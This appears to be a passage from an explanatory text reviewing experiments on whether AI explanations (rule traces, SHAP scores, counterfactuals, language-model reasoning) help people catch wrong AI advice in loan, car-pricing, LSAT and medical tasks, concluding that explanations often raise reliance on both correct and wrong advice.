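When Haag removed five unusual results, the average effect hardly changed and most of the variation between studies disappeared. The near-zero average is therefore probably typical of the experiments so far, rather than the result of large gains and losses cancelling out. Within each experiment, though, people given explanations may have followed more of both the correct and the wrong advice, which overall accuracy does not measure.

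### Rules among four kinds of loan explanation

Like van der Waa and colleagues (2021), Cau and Spano (2025) compared types of explanation. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, they asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's prediction with its confidence and its accuracy in tests. The other four groups also saw one type of explanation: three similar applications, SHAP scores, a rule called an anchor, or three counterfactuals.

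No two groups differed significantly in accuracy, even though one had no AI advice. Counterfactuals showed the strongest sign of improvement, but it missed the study's threshold for significance. People also found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP scores, which again suggests that an explanation's clarity is a poor guide to its usefulness.

The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect than any explanation. High confidence more than tripled the odds that people would agree with the prediction. Relying on stated confidence is sensible only if it is reliable. Participants had reason to be careful, because the display gave the AI's accuracy as 83% but it was right on only 63% of the loans they saw. Cau and Spano chose the cases this way to imitate a system that performs worse in use than in testing.

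Cau and Spano also measured people's *need for cognition*, which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard. People above and below the median didn't differ significantly in accuracy or in how difficult they found the task, although those who enjoy thinking hard might be expected to get more from explanations. Both groups said they had relied most on the application's details, then on the explanation, and least on the information about the AI. Cau and Spano suggest that the task, with eleven facts about each applicant, may have been complicated enough to hide any difference.

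Twelve participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, while another twelve found them hard to understand and complained that they came without "reasoning". Clancey had made the same complaint about the tetracycline rule. A separate procedure produced the rules by examining a forest of decision trees, so they were not the trace of a rule-based lending system. Participants also knew little about lending, and a loan officer might have noticed when a rule made no sense.

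### Accepting good and bad advice alike

Mishra and colleagues recorded responses to correct and wrong advice separately. Their 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had decided the right answers. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw a written explanation, some saw separate verdicts that the AI had based on the photographs and on the technical details, and some saw both:

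| Added to the overall advice | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by about five points from the top row to the bottom row, but people with the most information also rejected less of the wrong advice. The rise may not be a success for explanation, because the pattern is close to what would happen if people had simply agreed with the AI more often. The advice was right 75% of the time, so agreeing more often made them more accurate.

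Across all the groups, explanations significantly increased how often people followed correct advice but made no clear difference to how often they rejected wrong advice. The separate verdicts made people reject wrong advice significantly less often, partly because people took agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the AI was right. Agreement was not such a sign in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, showing the disagreement did not make people more careful.

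Anyone who had accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, better than the average in every group, but would also have accepted all of the AI's mistakes. An organisation that cares only about the number of right decisions might decide to leave the person out. The explanations in this experiment did not help people catch the AI's mistakes, which matters if an organisation employs them to do that.

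*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites other experiments in which explanations also made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether correct or incorrect, and did not improve the results of people and AI working together. Measures that made people think harder reduced overreliance, but people liked them less. A company that chooses explanations based on what users prefer may therefore choose ones that make them less careful.

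### Explanations that readers can check

Explanations have helped more when people could use them to check the answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern of shapes, with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam.

In the first of two experiments with the puzzles, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose significantly when they saw the explanation.

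In the experiments that followed, the AI was right in six of every ten problems. On the puzzles, explanations again gave no clear improvement over the AI's answer alone. People who saw explanations written by a language model corrected only 16.2% of its errors. The LSAT results were very different:

| Added to the AI's answer on the LSAT | Correct answers followed | Errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
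| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanations followed more of the AI's correct answers and corrected more of its errors. They were more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. Even the best group, however, missed more than half of the AI's errors. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

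One likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text and may notice a step that doesn't follow. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, which the reader has to turn back into shapes before checking the explanation. If this explains the difference, a short rule trace with facts that people can look up should be among the more helpful explanations. But Cohen and colleagues did not test rule traces, and their LSAT explanations were ordinary arguments for an answer.

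A visible mistake in an explanation can be especially useful for spotting a wrong answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations from a language model increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers cited sources and when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Polishing an AI's explanations could therefore do harm if it removes the inconsistencies but leaves the answer wrong.

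Looking at the evidence is also different from reading an argument based on it. In a fact-checking study described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. The correlations were small, and people who already distrusted the AI may simply have preferred the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026) treats evidence and explanations as separate ways to reduce overreliance, with evidence helping people judge the question for themselves and explanations helping them understand the AI.

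### What it costs to check

People who could check an explanation may decide that it isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) proposes that explanations did not reduce overreliance in earlier studies because people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefit. If the task is easy, people can check the AI's answer without an explanation, so adding one makes little difference. If the task is hard, an explanation that is easy to follow reduces the effort of checking.

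The experiments supported this account. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was harder. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand, and fell when people earned more for doing well. People would also give up some money to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

Participants may have little money to gain from checking the AI's advice. Cau and Spano paid £0.12 for each correct loan decision, in a study that otherwise paid about £9 an hour. Someone who believed the AI was right 83% of the time would expect it to be wrong on 17% of loans, so even checking that caught every mistake would earn them only about 2p more per loan, or roughly eight seconds' pay. Many people try to do well anyway, but their incentives are weaker than those of a doctor whose patient might die.

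*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians sometimes relied too much on AI when they were short of time or when the explanations were very reassuring. Overreliance is not inevitable, though, and the same review describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' performance, measured as both agreeing with correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

### Expertise and trust

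Checking advice also requires knowledge. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that doctors who were not experts at the task gained considerably from explained advice when it was correct, and that the effects differed for experts. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites research in which explanations supported less experienced staff but took extra effort to use and risked confirming what people already believed. The people who gain most from correct advice may also be the least able to notice when it is wrong. Most experiments can't settle this because they don't test experts. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices.

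A person's trust in the AI also changes from one case to the next. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had members of the public answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

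Srinivasan and Thomason then matched the explanation to the person's trust. The AI gave reasons for its answer if trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong if trust was above 8, such as symptoms that would also fit another disease. The supporting reasons reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13% to 31%, and the opposing reasons reduced overreliance at high trust by 10% to 23%. Both made final decisions more accurate. Showing supporting reasons every time helped less and made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate overall.

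A ten-second pause before people could decide also reduced overreliance when trust was high, although it gave them no new information. Explanations may therefore help partly by making people stop and think.

This method would be difficult to use at work because it relied on people reporting their trust after every problem. When the researchers tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, the results weren't accurate enough. Loan officers also don't find out straight away whether they were right, so they would have less to base their trust on. The groups in the study were also small, with 20 doctors in each.

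In the main experiments, the AI was a simulation that chose right or wrong answers at random, at a set rate. A language model had written reasons for and against every possible answer in advance, so the explanations did not describe how the AI had reached its answers. They still improved decisions, like the imaginary highlighting system that helped its users by marking random words.

### What a loan officer could verify

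Suppose the toy lender's program advises refusing an applicant with a stable income, a past default and no guarantor, and the default is a clerical error. The explanations differ in how easily they would help the officer discover it:

- **A rule trace** gives the officer two facts to look up, the default and the missing guarantor, and the rules show that correcting either would change the decision.
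- **A SHAP explanation** might lead the officer to the same record, but not show whether correcting it would be enough.
- **A counterfactual** saying that the applicant would have got the loan without the default identifies one fact worth checking and shows that it matters. If the program chose the guarantor for its counterfactual instead, the officer might never look at the default.
- **A language model's written reasoning** may mention the default clearly, but the officer can't be sure that the model relied on it.

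The rule trace works well here because the policy has only two rules and the mistake is in a fact that the officer can look up. With hundreds of rules, a counterfactual might help the officer find the mistake faster.

The officer may also want to know whether the applicant would repay, but this is harder to check. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that in many uses of decision support, people effectively cannot verify the advice when they have to decide. The officer can confirm that an applicant has defaulted before and that the program applied its policy correctly, but nobody will know for years whether refusing the loan was a mistake. The officer may never find out, because an applicant who is refused never gets the chance to repay.
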